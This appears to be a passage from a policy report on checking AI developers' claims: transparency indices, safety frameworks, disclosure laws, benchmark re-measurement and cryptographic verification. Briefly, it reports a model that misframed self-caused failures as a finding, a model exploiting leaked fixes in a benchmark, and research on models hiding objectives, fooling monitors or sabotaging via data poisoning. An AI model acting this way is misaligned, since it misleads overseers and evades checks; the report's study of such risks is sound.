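*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns one point on an indicator if it discloses a particular piece of information, such as the code behind a test. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each company independently on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores, and these challenges raised scores by almost ten points on average.

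The results for tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards show a consistent pattern.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the capability tests | 0 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
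| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

Nearly all the companies published capability scores, but few gave outsiders enough information to reproduce them. None disclosed the overlap between training data and tests, so readers could not tell how much it had raised the scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities because capability scores help sell a model, while risk results may expose the company to lawsuits.

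The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025. Neither shift is a reliable measure of how companies' behavior changed. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which led the companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For 2025 the researchers made many of the 100 indicators stricter and replaced others, so that 55 were new and nine stayed the same. The set of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored for the first time.

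Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. The number of companies submitting reports also fell from 14 to seven.

The index gives developers points for disclosing information, whether or not it is true, which is a bigger problem for judging inflated claims. A developer that publishes the best of ten benchmark runs gets the same point for disclosing capability tests as one that publishes the average of all ten. The points for disclosing code and prompts are more useful because they go to companies that make their results easier to disprove.

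A score of zero can also be misleading. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored companies on public evidence that they had kept promises made in 2023. The average score was 52%, but 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their models' parameters from theft. Wan and colleagues later found that eight of their 13 companies disclosed such protections, partly because the index had prompted them to. Some of the companies that scored zero may therefore have had protections they hadn't disclosed.

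IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in between. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. If so, publishing rankings will improve the worst disclosures more than those of the leading developers.

### Promises too vague to break

To check whether a developer followed its own safety rules, an outsider must first know what the rules require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frontier AI frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations from the framework and the reasoning behind the score.

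The 12 companies' frameworks scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve their frameworks considerably by adopting existing practices. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

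Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promised only to consider a pause can continue development without breaking that promise, so even an outsider with full access to its records could not show that continuing was a violation.

The Midas Project could complain about OpenAI's missing risk tiers because OpenAI had promised to assign them. Developers may therefore prefer vague promises, since outsiders can more easily tell when a precise one is broken. A law that enforces voluntary frameworks without specifying what they must contain could strengthen this preference.

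Developers can also weaken a promise after making it. In the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+ and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Stelling and colleagues note that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. A dated log would take little effort to keep and would at least make each change visible.

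The framework scores share the Transparency Index's basic weakness. Stelling and colleagues warn that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. A company could raise its score by promising an internal audit that it never carries out, or score badly despite having a strict internal process because it doesn't describe it.

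Researchers who rely on public documents often recognise the limits of what they can check. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about monitoring their models' written reasoning. It recommends repeating the audit with evaluators inside the companies or with an independent verification organisation.

### Duties that nobody can check

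Laws that require developers to publish missing details often disappoint, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. It examines laws on training data, such as a Californian law that makes developers post high-level summaries of their datasets, and identifies three "disclosure fallacies".

One problem is a specification gap, where the information a law requires doesn't serve the law's purpose. An author who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book learns little from a summary that lists "books" as a source. A law meant to prevent inflated benchmark scores will achieve little if it requires only "a summary of testing", because readers can't repeat a test from a summary.

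The enforcement gap is the difference between what developers must disclose and what anyone checks for accuracy. Shen and colleagues point out that questioning a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer told the truth about how much it paid data workers. They suggest that pressure to verify disclosures may have to come from people who know the facts, such as the workers.

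Even accurate disclosures can fail to change what developers do or what the public understands. Shen and colleagues call this the impact gap. For example, a developer might accurately report a weak safety test in an appendix that no customer reads.

The argument concerns training data, and it applies more strongly to some claims about models than to others. Outsiders can often check benchmark scores, so the enforcement gap for them is fairly narrow. It is much wider for a developer's statement that it has listed every test it ran. Shen and colleagues make a similar distinction for data, between checking that a developer used the data it listed and checking that it listed all the data it used. The second is very difficult for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

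A disclosure duty may improve reporting even if nobody can check whether companies comply, since some will obey it anyway. But it then puts honest developers at a disadvantage, because a rival can publish its best run and falsely say it made only one.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by deciding, before they impose a duty, how someone would discover a breach of it. If developers must list all their tests, for example, the law could open computing logs to inspection and protect employees who report omissions. Other duties need rewording. A requirement to "describe your efforts to find dangerous capabilities" invites a vague answer. Lawmakers could instead require developers to state the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, which an inspector can compare with records.

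### What reporting standards ask for

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to standardise how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society on the first version, which covers benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse. Developers can use STREAM as a template for their reports, and outsiders can use it to grade them.

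A report that meets the standard identifies the threat the test relates to and gives an example question, the number of questions, and the grading method. It also identifies the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation methods, meaning the work done to get the model to perform at its best. It gives the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and either a human baseline or the reason none was suitable.

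These details would reveal several weaknesses in the ProtocolQA claim. Suppose the test had 100 questions and the model answered 50 correctly. The standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. If experts averaged 54% on the same questions, the developer could not conclude that the model was worse than the experts. Running the same questions again would reduce the random variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

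Each item in a report limits some forms of inflation and leaves others open.

| Item in the report | Inflation it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs, with the average and spread | Selective reporting of the best run | The developer understates the number of runs |
| Prompts, tools, scoring code and attempts per task | False figures and favourable conditions, because others can repeat the test | Contamination raises the score in both tests |
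| Elicitation effort and active safeguards | Favourable conditions in tests of dangerous abilities | A skilled attacker tries harder than the developer did |
| Uncertainty and number of questions | Unsupported conclusions from small differences | The questions measure the wrong ability |
| Every test run, including those on earlier versions | Selective reporting and omission | The list is incomplete |
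| The result that would have changed the decision | Unsupported conclusions | The developer sets a threshold that is too lenient |

STREAM asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would falsify their overall conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. A developer that never named a threshold can describe almost any score as low. But if a developer commits to stronger safeguards for scores above 54%, and its model scores 57%, it can't describe the result as reassuring without admitting that it has changed its mind.

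STREAM also calls for developers to report how much time they allowed for interpreting results before deployment, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. This information could reveal a rushed decision that the scores alone would not show. But a developer can easily deny that anyone disagreed, so employees who say otherwise would need protection.

STREAM's summary checklist has no item for listing every test the developer ran, so a developer could describe one benchmark perfectly and leave out a worse result on another. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers this gap with questions about whether the developer ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and how the developer addressed the risk of selective reporting.

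It also suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of a confidential test plan. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and any change to the document produces a different string. The developer can publish the hash before testing and show the plan to an inspector afterwards, proving that it did not alter the plan. But a developer could prepare several plans, publish a hash of each, and reveal only the one that suited its results. A regulator would therefore need to register every hash and require the developer to reveal every plan, at least to an inspector.

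Chaudhury also proposes a disclosure standard to address the failures found in the 61 claims. Ambiguous wording and incomplete protocols are among the main failures, so developers could make many more claims checkable with little effort. Better documents alone would not help where the reader lacks access to the evaluation.

#### Models that only the company uses

Access is hardest to arrange for models that a developer uses internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of models that carry out privileged tasks such as AI research, evaluating other models or maintaining important infrastructure. For example, developers would report how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process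 a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors.

Developers' current claims about internal use of their models are hard to check. Charnock and colleagues mention Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model raised staff productivity fourfold on average. An outsider would need the underlying survey answers or work records to confirm such a figure.

The proposed disclosures would make such claims more specific, but outsiders could verify very few of them. Although outsiders could rerun a benchmark if the developer later released the same model, they could not observe how often a human had reviewed the model's work six months earlier. A duty to report on internal use would do little to close the enforcement gap without a right to inspect records.

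### Secrecy, misuse and box-ticking

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that information about internal models could reveal a company's research strategy, and that a visible shift of computing power towards AI research could push rivals to speed up. They recommend publishing summaries, delaying sensitive details, or giving those details to regulators and trusted third parties. Brundage and colleagues similarly conclude that public transparency can't be enough because some important details must stay confidential.

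This objection is weak for several of the most useful items. Disclosing the number of runs, the uncertainty and the threshold for a decision reveals almost nothing about how to build a model. The objection is stronger for the software and prompts that help a model perform well, which may be valuable products themselves, and for private test questions, which must stay out of training data.

Publishing some details could help people cause harm. A report on a biological test might reveal which questions a model answers well, and a description of safeguards might help attackers evade them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. This is a reasonable solution, but it turns part of the disclosure into an independent assessment,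 so the statement should cover what the body examined and concluded.

Reporting also takes time, and developers often write system cards under tight deadlines. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and argue that a common standard would make reporting more efficient, because staff wouldn't have to work out what to include. For internal models, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores with each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

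The most serious objection to STREAM is that a developer could meet all its reporting criteria with a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or the conclusions. A full report at least lets a specialist see that a test had only 20 questions or no human baseline. But customers may take a high reporting grade to mean that the model is safe, so anyone who publishes such grades should say what the grades measure.

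*Don't Trust the Process* discusses cryptographic and statistical methods for checking AI companies' claims, and warns that verifiability can itself undermine accountability. More technical checks don't remove this danger, because a valid cryptographic proof that a developer ran a particular test on a particular model doesn't show whether the test was any good.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives policymakers three questions that address this problem more directly: what exactly is the claim, what did the benchmark test, and what evidence connects the two? The ProtocolQA claim lacks evidence that people who do badly on the questions also struggle with dangerous laboratory work. More runs or a more detailed description of the scoring would not supply that evidence.

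The evidence needed to check some safety claims may not exist yet. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of a model's outputs can't establish that it has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during a test may give the same answers as one that has none. Even if a developer published every prompt, answer and score from such a test, readers couldn't tell whether the model had a hidden objective.

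## Capability scores re-measured by independent testers

Outsiders can check many benchmark scores by rerunning the test, and they usually get similar scores for well-known models. Misleading comparisons are a bigger problem than false figures, and rerunning the test often does not expose them.

### How often scores hold up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the scores developers reported on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with those it measured itself. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

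| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
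| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch divided the gap between the reported score and its own by the standard error of its own measurement. All eight results fell between −1 and 1, and only a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 would have been statistically significant. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement seems to be rare.

This test could detect only large exaggerations. OpenAI could have overstated GPT-5's score by four points and still passed. Most of the standard error seems to come from the small number of questions, since √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) is about 2.5 points. But the developers used the same 198 questions, so much of that uncertainty should cancel out in a question-by-question comparison, which would detect smaller gaps.

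Most of the gaps also favour the developer. Mistral hadn't reported a score, so Epoch used another tester's figure that the company had endorsed. Of the other seven gaps, six favour the developer, and the average is 1.1 points. If errors were equally likely to go either way, at least six of seven would favour the developer about 6% of the time. The pattern could easily be luck, or developers may have chosen settings that suited their models slightly better.

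A wider comparison from 2026 also points to a small average gap between developers' scores and independent ones. *How We Built This*, which explains the project's methods, gives 0.2 points as typical. The project started with about 5,000 scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis and 2,300 reported by developers, but only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sources. The average is only a rough guide, because the project relied on AI models to match up the data and its own audit found 27 problems with the method. The lack of overlap matters more, because most benchmarks had scores from only one source, and a developer that wanted to exaggerate could choose a benchmark that nobody else runs.

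Some gaps are larger. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to different test settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't publish them. This model is not in the comparison of eight models because Anthropic had a better one by then.

GPQA Diamond is also no longer a good test of the newest models. Experts with PhDs score 65% on it, while the top model now scores 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Developers now advertise scores on harder, more complicated tests, and those scores could agree less well with independent testers' results.

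### Why honest testers get different scores

A benchmark's name does not fully specify the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how choices at almost every step affect the score, some much more than others.

| What differs | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt, and how randomly the model picks its words | 74% to 80% for one model on GPQA Diamond, within the margin of error |
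| The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on a coding benchmark |
| The interface through which the tester calls the model | 3 points on a coding benchmark by OpenAI's account, and 23 on a customer-service benchmark by MiniMax's |
| The company hosting the model | About 80% at the best hosts and under 40% at the worst for GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond |

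The scaffold is especially important for tests where a model works through a long task, such as fixing a software bug. A tester can use the same scaffold for every model, which makes comparisons fairer, or run each model in its own company's product, which shows more of what the model can do. Both choices are reasonable, but the comparison is unfair when a developer runs its own model in a polished product and compares the result with a rival's score from a basic scaffold.

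Hosting matters for open-weight models because any company can run a copy. Epoch found that some hosts cut answers short, rejected requests when busy, or ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Epoch counted these failures as wrong answers in this experiment, although it normally fixes them before publishing a score. The GLM-4.6 figures come from a chart described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

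An outside score can be less accurate than the developer's. Hosting faults were worse for newer models, the ones readers most want to know about. Strict marking can also understate ability. Epoch gave Yi-34B-Chat 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model often failed to put its answer in the required format.

Extra attempts raise scores too, though usually by less than the simple formula for independent attempts predicts. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, Sol would have solved 96% within four, so it evidently had little chance on many of the tasks even with repeated attempts.

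A tester may not know which model answered. Anthropic screened requests to Claude Fable 5 for dangerous topics, and in its own apps an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A tester who didn't search the logs would have published a score based on answers from both models.

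A ten-point gap between a developer's score and an independent tester's is poor evidence of dishonesty by itself. A regulator would first need to know the prompt, scaffold, number of attempts and exact model version, which reporting standards already ask developers to publish. Requiring developers to disclose these details would make independent re-measurement much more informative, because a gap that remains when a tester uses the published settings has fewer innocent explanations.

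### True figures that mislead

When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, research chief Mark Chen said it could score over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. No other available model scored more than 2%. After o3 went on sale in April 2025, Epoch, which created the benchmark, measured its score at about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

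OpenAI had not necessarily lied. Chen mentioned that the high score required "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning o3 used a lot of computing power on each problem. The results OpenAI published in December also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Epoch used a newer version of the benchmark and probably a different set-up, and the o3 on sale used less computing power than the version OpenAI had tested.

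A customer who remembered the 25% score would have expected too much of the model. Epoch corrected that impression within days of the launch, but if developers had been required to publish scores for the version they sell, customers would have had the right score on launch day. Outsiders could not have re-measured the score any sooner, because the model was not released until four months after the announcement.

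#### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena rates models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a very high Arena rating, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower. Pardasani and Singh (2026) note in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later confirmed the incident in an interview.

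*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before the Llama 4 release. It argued that large developers gained an unfair advantage by testing many variants and publishing only the best. The Arena replied that any developer could test models before release, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others.

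Choosing the best of 27 variants can raise a rating through luck, as with the best of ten benchmark runs, even if the variants are equally good. In that case, with a standard error of ten rating points, the boost is typically about 20 points. It fades if the Arena keeps collecting votes on the released model.

But variants also differ in ways that voters notice, such as friendliness or length. A developer that picks the variant voters prefer gets an advantage that more votes won't remove, and that may have little to do with whether the model gives correct answers. Equal access to private testing makes the contest fairer between developers, but readers may still mistake a popular style for greater ability.

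#### Recent comparisons

Some charts from 2026 have similar problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models learn unfamiliar interactive tasks. The software company MindStudio points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in the chart did not. The adapter is defensible if OpenAI's products work the same way, but the chart still cannot show how much of the lead came from the model rather than the adapter.

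OpenAI also advertised a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known security flaws. noze reproduces a separate ExploitBench result for June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39%. The newer tasks may be harder, or information about the older flaws may have been in the training data. Outsiders can't easily find out, because OpenAI got its highest cybersecurity scores from a version without the safeguards on the public model.

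Missing tasks can also distort a comparison. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Astra's score covered 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable.

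Suppose Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks. Its average over all 122 would be about 46% with zeros on the missing nine and 54% with full marks. The exclusions could therefore have changed the gap by almost four points in either direction.

The Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects to a professional standard, handled the same problem better. Its testers could evaluate Claude Fable 5 on only 218 of 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. They published both its 16.1% success rate on those projects and the 14.6% it would have scored if it had failed the other 22, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports.

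#### Successes without a failure count

Developers also announce individual achievements, such as solving a famous mathematics problem. The solution may be correct and important, but readers rarely learn how many other problems the model tried or how much help it had. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) address this with a fixed set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave each of five models a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance, and required solutions that a computer could check.

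GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. This shows how rarely the models succeeded on a list chosen by others and with a small budget, which readers can't learn from a series of announced successes. It doesn't cast doubt on the problems that AI has solved elsewhere, sometimes with far more computing power.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Many customers care about benchmarks mainly as a guide to whether a model can do their work. Epoch tested models on tasks from its own office, such as analysing data, designing charts and planning research. Its staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of employees.

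Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report the October results in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every submission, so these scores don't mean it could hand over 65% of the work. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

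In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Fable and Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks, 17 points below Fable. The October version of Astra had also averaged 65%, although OpenAI reported that the newer version scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam.

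The 17-point gap is strong evidence that models with equal benchmark scores can differ in usefulness to a particular employer. It is weaker evidence that Fable is better at work in general, because all the tasks came from one research organisation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though it rates the model poor at software engineering. Both rankings could be right for the work they cover.

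An overall benchmark score can hide differences between areas. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering part.

Epoch's average has its own selection problem because it leaves out some work that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but a reader who wants to know how much of a job AI can automate needs to see them too.

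Hand grading is slow and expensive, so testers would like AI models to do it. The Remote Labor Index tried this, and the AI grader ranked the models in the right order but greatly inflated their scores. The Decoder reports that its score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had produced an attractive fake picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed, and a grader had to open the 3D model to notice the flaws.

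### Testing the testers

Outside testers can have conflicts of interest, and they make mistakes. OpenAI funded the development of the FrontierMath benchmark, but the public learned this only after the company had announced that o3 scored 25% on it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. This does not prove that it trained o3 on them, but readers needed to know about both the funding and the access to judge the score.

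Epoch AI later published a much lower score for o3 than its funder, OpenAI, had advertised, which is good evidence that the money did not buy a favourable result. Epoch also keeps some problems from OpenAI so that it can check whether a model does worse on them. It now says that philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of its benchmarking, and that commissioned work pays for some projects. A rule on independent assessment should require each result to be published with details of who funded the testing and who could see the questions.

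In 2026 Epoch also reported errors in FrontierMath's questions. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score 95%. A higher score would suggest that the model had seen the official answers or had made the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. A few faulty questions could therefore affect how to interpret the 98% that OpenAI reports on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

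Testers' choices can also change a ranking without any change in the models. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis revised its overall index twice in about a week. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61, then 57 to 55, and then the two tied at 53. The company had good reasons for its changes. For example, it dropped GPQA Diamond because scores were close to the maximum. But a developer could have quoted whichever version suited it, so any claim based on an index should name the version.

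AI graders may be biased if they know which model wrote an answer. Pardasani and Singh had seven models score answers to 58 questions, with and without the writer's name shown. Some scores changed noticeably when the grader knew the name, but only three of the 36 comparisons in the two main tables were statistically significant, and about two would be expected by chance. Hiding the names is an easy precaution, but this experiment gives little idea of how large the bias is.

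### What technical safeguards can prove

Several technical methods could make a score more trustworthy, but each addresses only some of the doubts an outsider might have. If a developer claims that its model solved 400 of 500 coding tasks, an outsider might question whether the model had seen the tasks before, whether it solved 400 of them, and whether it was the same model the developer sells.

#### Private test sets

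A private test set helps stop models from scoring well by memorising answers. Scale AI's paper *Math* describes how 44 people wrote 1,000 new school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular public benchmark. A second group solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Scale AI discarded any problem where the two groups' answers differed. It published only 50. If a model scores 95% on the public benchmark and 85% on equally hard private problems, it has probably memorised some of the public answers.

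Testing a closed model can reveal private questions to its developer, because they pass through the developer's computers. Anthropic, for example, required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Scale AI acknowledges that its approach depends on developers not training on the questions. Testers can reduce the risk by replacing questions often, but they then have to show that the new ones are equally hard. Keeping questions secret also doesn't make them relevant, as illustrated by the three benchmarks that became worse guides to usefulness in the simulated market.

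#### Published logs

A log records each question, the model's answer and the mark. If the developer published its logs, a reader could count the 400 successes and look for false ones.

Reading detailed test results can reveal cheating that the overall score doesn't show. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on a benchmark of software bugs, but The Decoder reports that the test environment accidentally included later versions of the code. The model had looked up the fixes in those versions. An outside developer discovered the problem soon after the release, but the score had already attracted a lot of attention.

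Logs cannot show that a developer published every run, and publishing them conflicts with keeping test questions secret. Epoch lets people read full logs for GPQA Diamond, but for FrontierMath it publishes them only for ten public questions. A regulator could avoid this conflict by inspecting the private logs itself.

#### Hash commitments

A tester can publish a hash of the answers before a test and release the answers afterwards, just as a developer can with a test plan.

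If a result has few possible values, such as a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. The tester therefore adds a long random string, called a salt, to the result before hashing it, and reveals both afterwards. Pardasani and Singh use this method to make graders commit to a score before they learn which model they are marking.

Eleven mathematicians used a similar procedure in a project called First Proof. They chose ten problems that they had solved but not published, encrypted the solutions, and released the problems on 5 February 2026. They planned to reveal the solutions eight days later, according to Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). This procedure kept AI companies from looking up the solutions and the mathematicians from quietly changing them after seeing the companies' attempts.

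A commitment shows that information existed at a certain time and has not changed since, but not that the information was true. A developer could commit to an invented score of 400.

#### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can show which program produced a result. This usually works as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read.
2. The developer loads the model, and the tester loads the questions and scoring program. Both can be encrypted so that neither party sees the other's material.
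3. The chip calculates hashes of the model, questions and program, then runs the test.
4. The chip uses its key to sign a statement containing the hashes and the score.
5. Outsiders check the signature using a public key from the manufacturer.

This process, called attestation, would confirm that a particular model got 400 out of 500 on a specific set of tasks. It would also keep private questions hidden from the developer. Outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume nobody has broken into the chip. They also need evidence that customers get the same model, such as a hash from the chips that run the commercial service.

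#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It then runs the model on a question and produces a proof that the answer came from the committed parameters. Outsiders can check the proof without learning the parameters. Pardasani and Singh note that this would stop a developer from secretly using a larger model to get a better score.

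Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, which makes the method hard to use for a long benchmark on a very large model. A developer could also run the benchmark ten times and publish valid proofs for only the best run, because proofs of individual answers don't reveal other runs. Attestation has the same weakness unless the hardware keeps a complete count of runs and the developer has no other computers to practise on.

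#### What remains unproven

The methods work best together. For the claim of 400 out of 500, private questions would address memorisation, an attestation or proof would establish the score, and a registered test plan would make selective reporting harder.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | The model had not seen the questions, if they did not leak | Whether the questions are correct and relevant |
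| Published logs | How the model answered and how the tester marked it | Whether there were other runs |
| Hash commitment | Nobody changed the plan, answers or score after a certain date | Whether the committed information was true |
| Secure hardware | A particular model and test produced the score | Whether the hardware is secure and customers get that model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model produced the answers | Whether there were other runs and customers get that model |

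*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying a model's properties and making audits verifiable as unsolved problems, and describes many of the proposed tools as speculative. A law that depended on zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models would therefore be premature, but regulators could require private test questions, logs and registered hashes now.

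Even if all five methods worked perfectly, they would establish only what happened in the test. They could not show that a model that solved 400 unfamiliar tasks "does the work of a professional software engineer", because the tasks might leave out talking to customers, maintaining old code or deciding what to build. Testing that claim requires comparing benchmark results with performance on actual jobs, as Epoch did with its own work.

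## Outside assessments of safety claims with access to internal information

A claim of low risk rests on more than a single test, so nobody can check it by rerunning one. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's review, the argument covers eight possible routes, including poisoning the training data of future models. It also relies on four general claims, one of which is that the model's limited planning ability and the company's own monitoring and security make ambitious harmful actions very difficult. An outsider could question Opus 4.6 at length without learning how good that monitoring is.

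Even an accurate test can mislead people who treat it as evidence about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Suppose an assessor tests a developer's public chatbot and correctly finds that it is well controlled. The developer may also:

- run an unreleased model with wider permissions on the company's own computers;
- loosen a filter or give the chatbot a new tool a week after the test;
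- connect the model to software that chains many steps together and causes harm that no single conversation would reveal;
- protect the public service well but store the model on poorly guarded servers, where a thief could copy it and run it without safeguards.

To rule these out, an assessor has to see the company's internal systems, records and decisions.

### What each level of assurance leaves on trust

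Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the assessor sees | What it takes on trust | Duration | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, an overview of its safeguards and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about its training and practices | Weeks to a few months | Already feasible |
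| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of test logs, computing and decision records, past incidents, and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the assessor | Months at least | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
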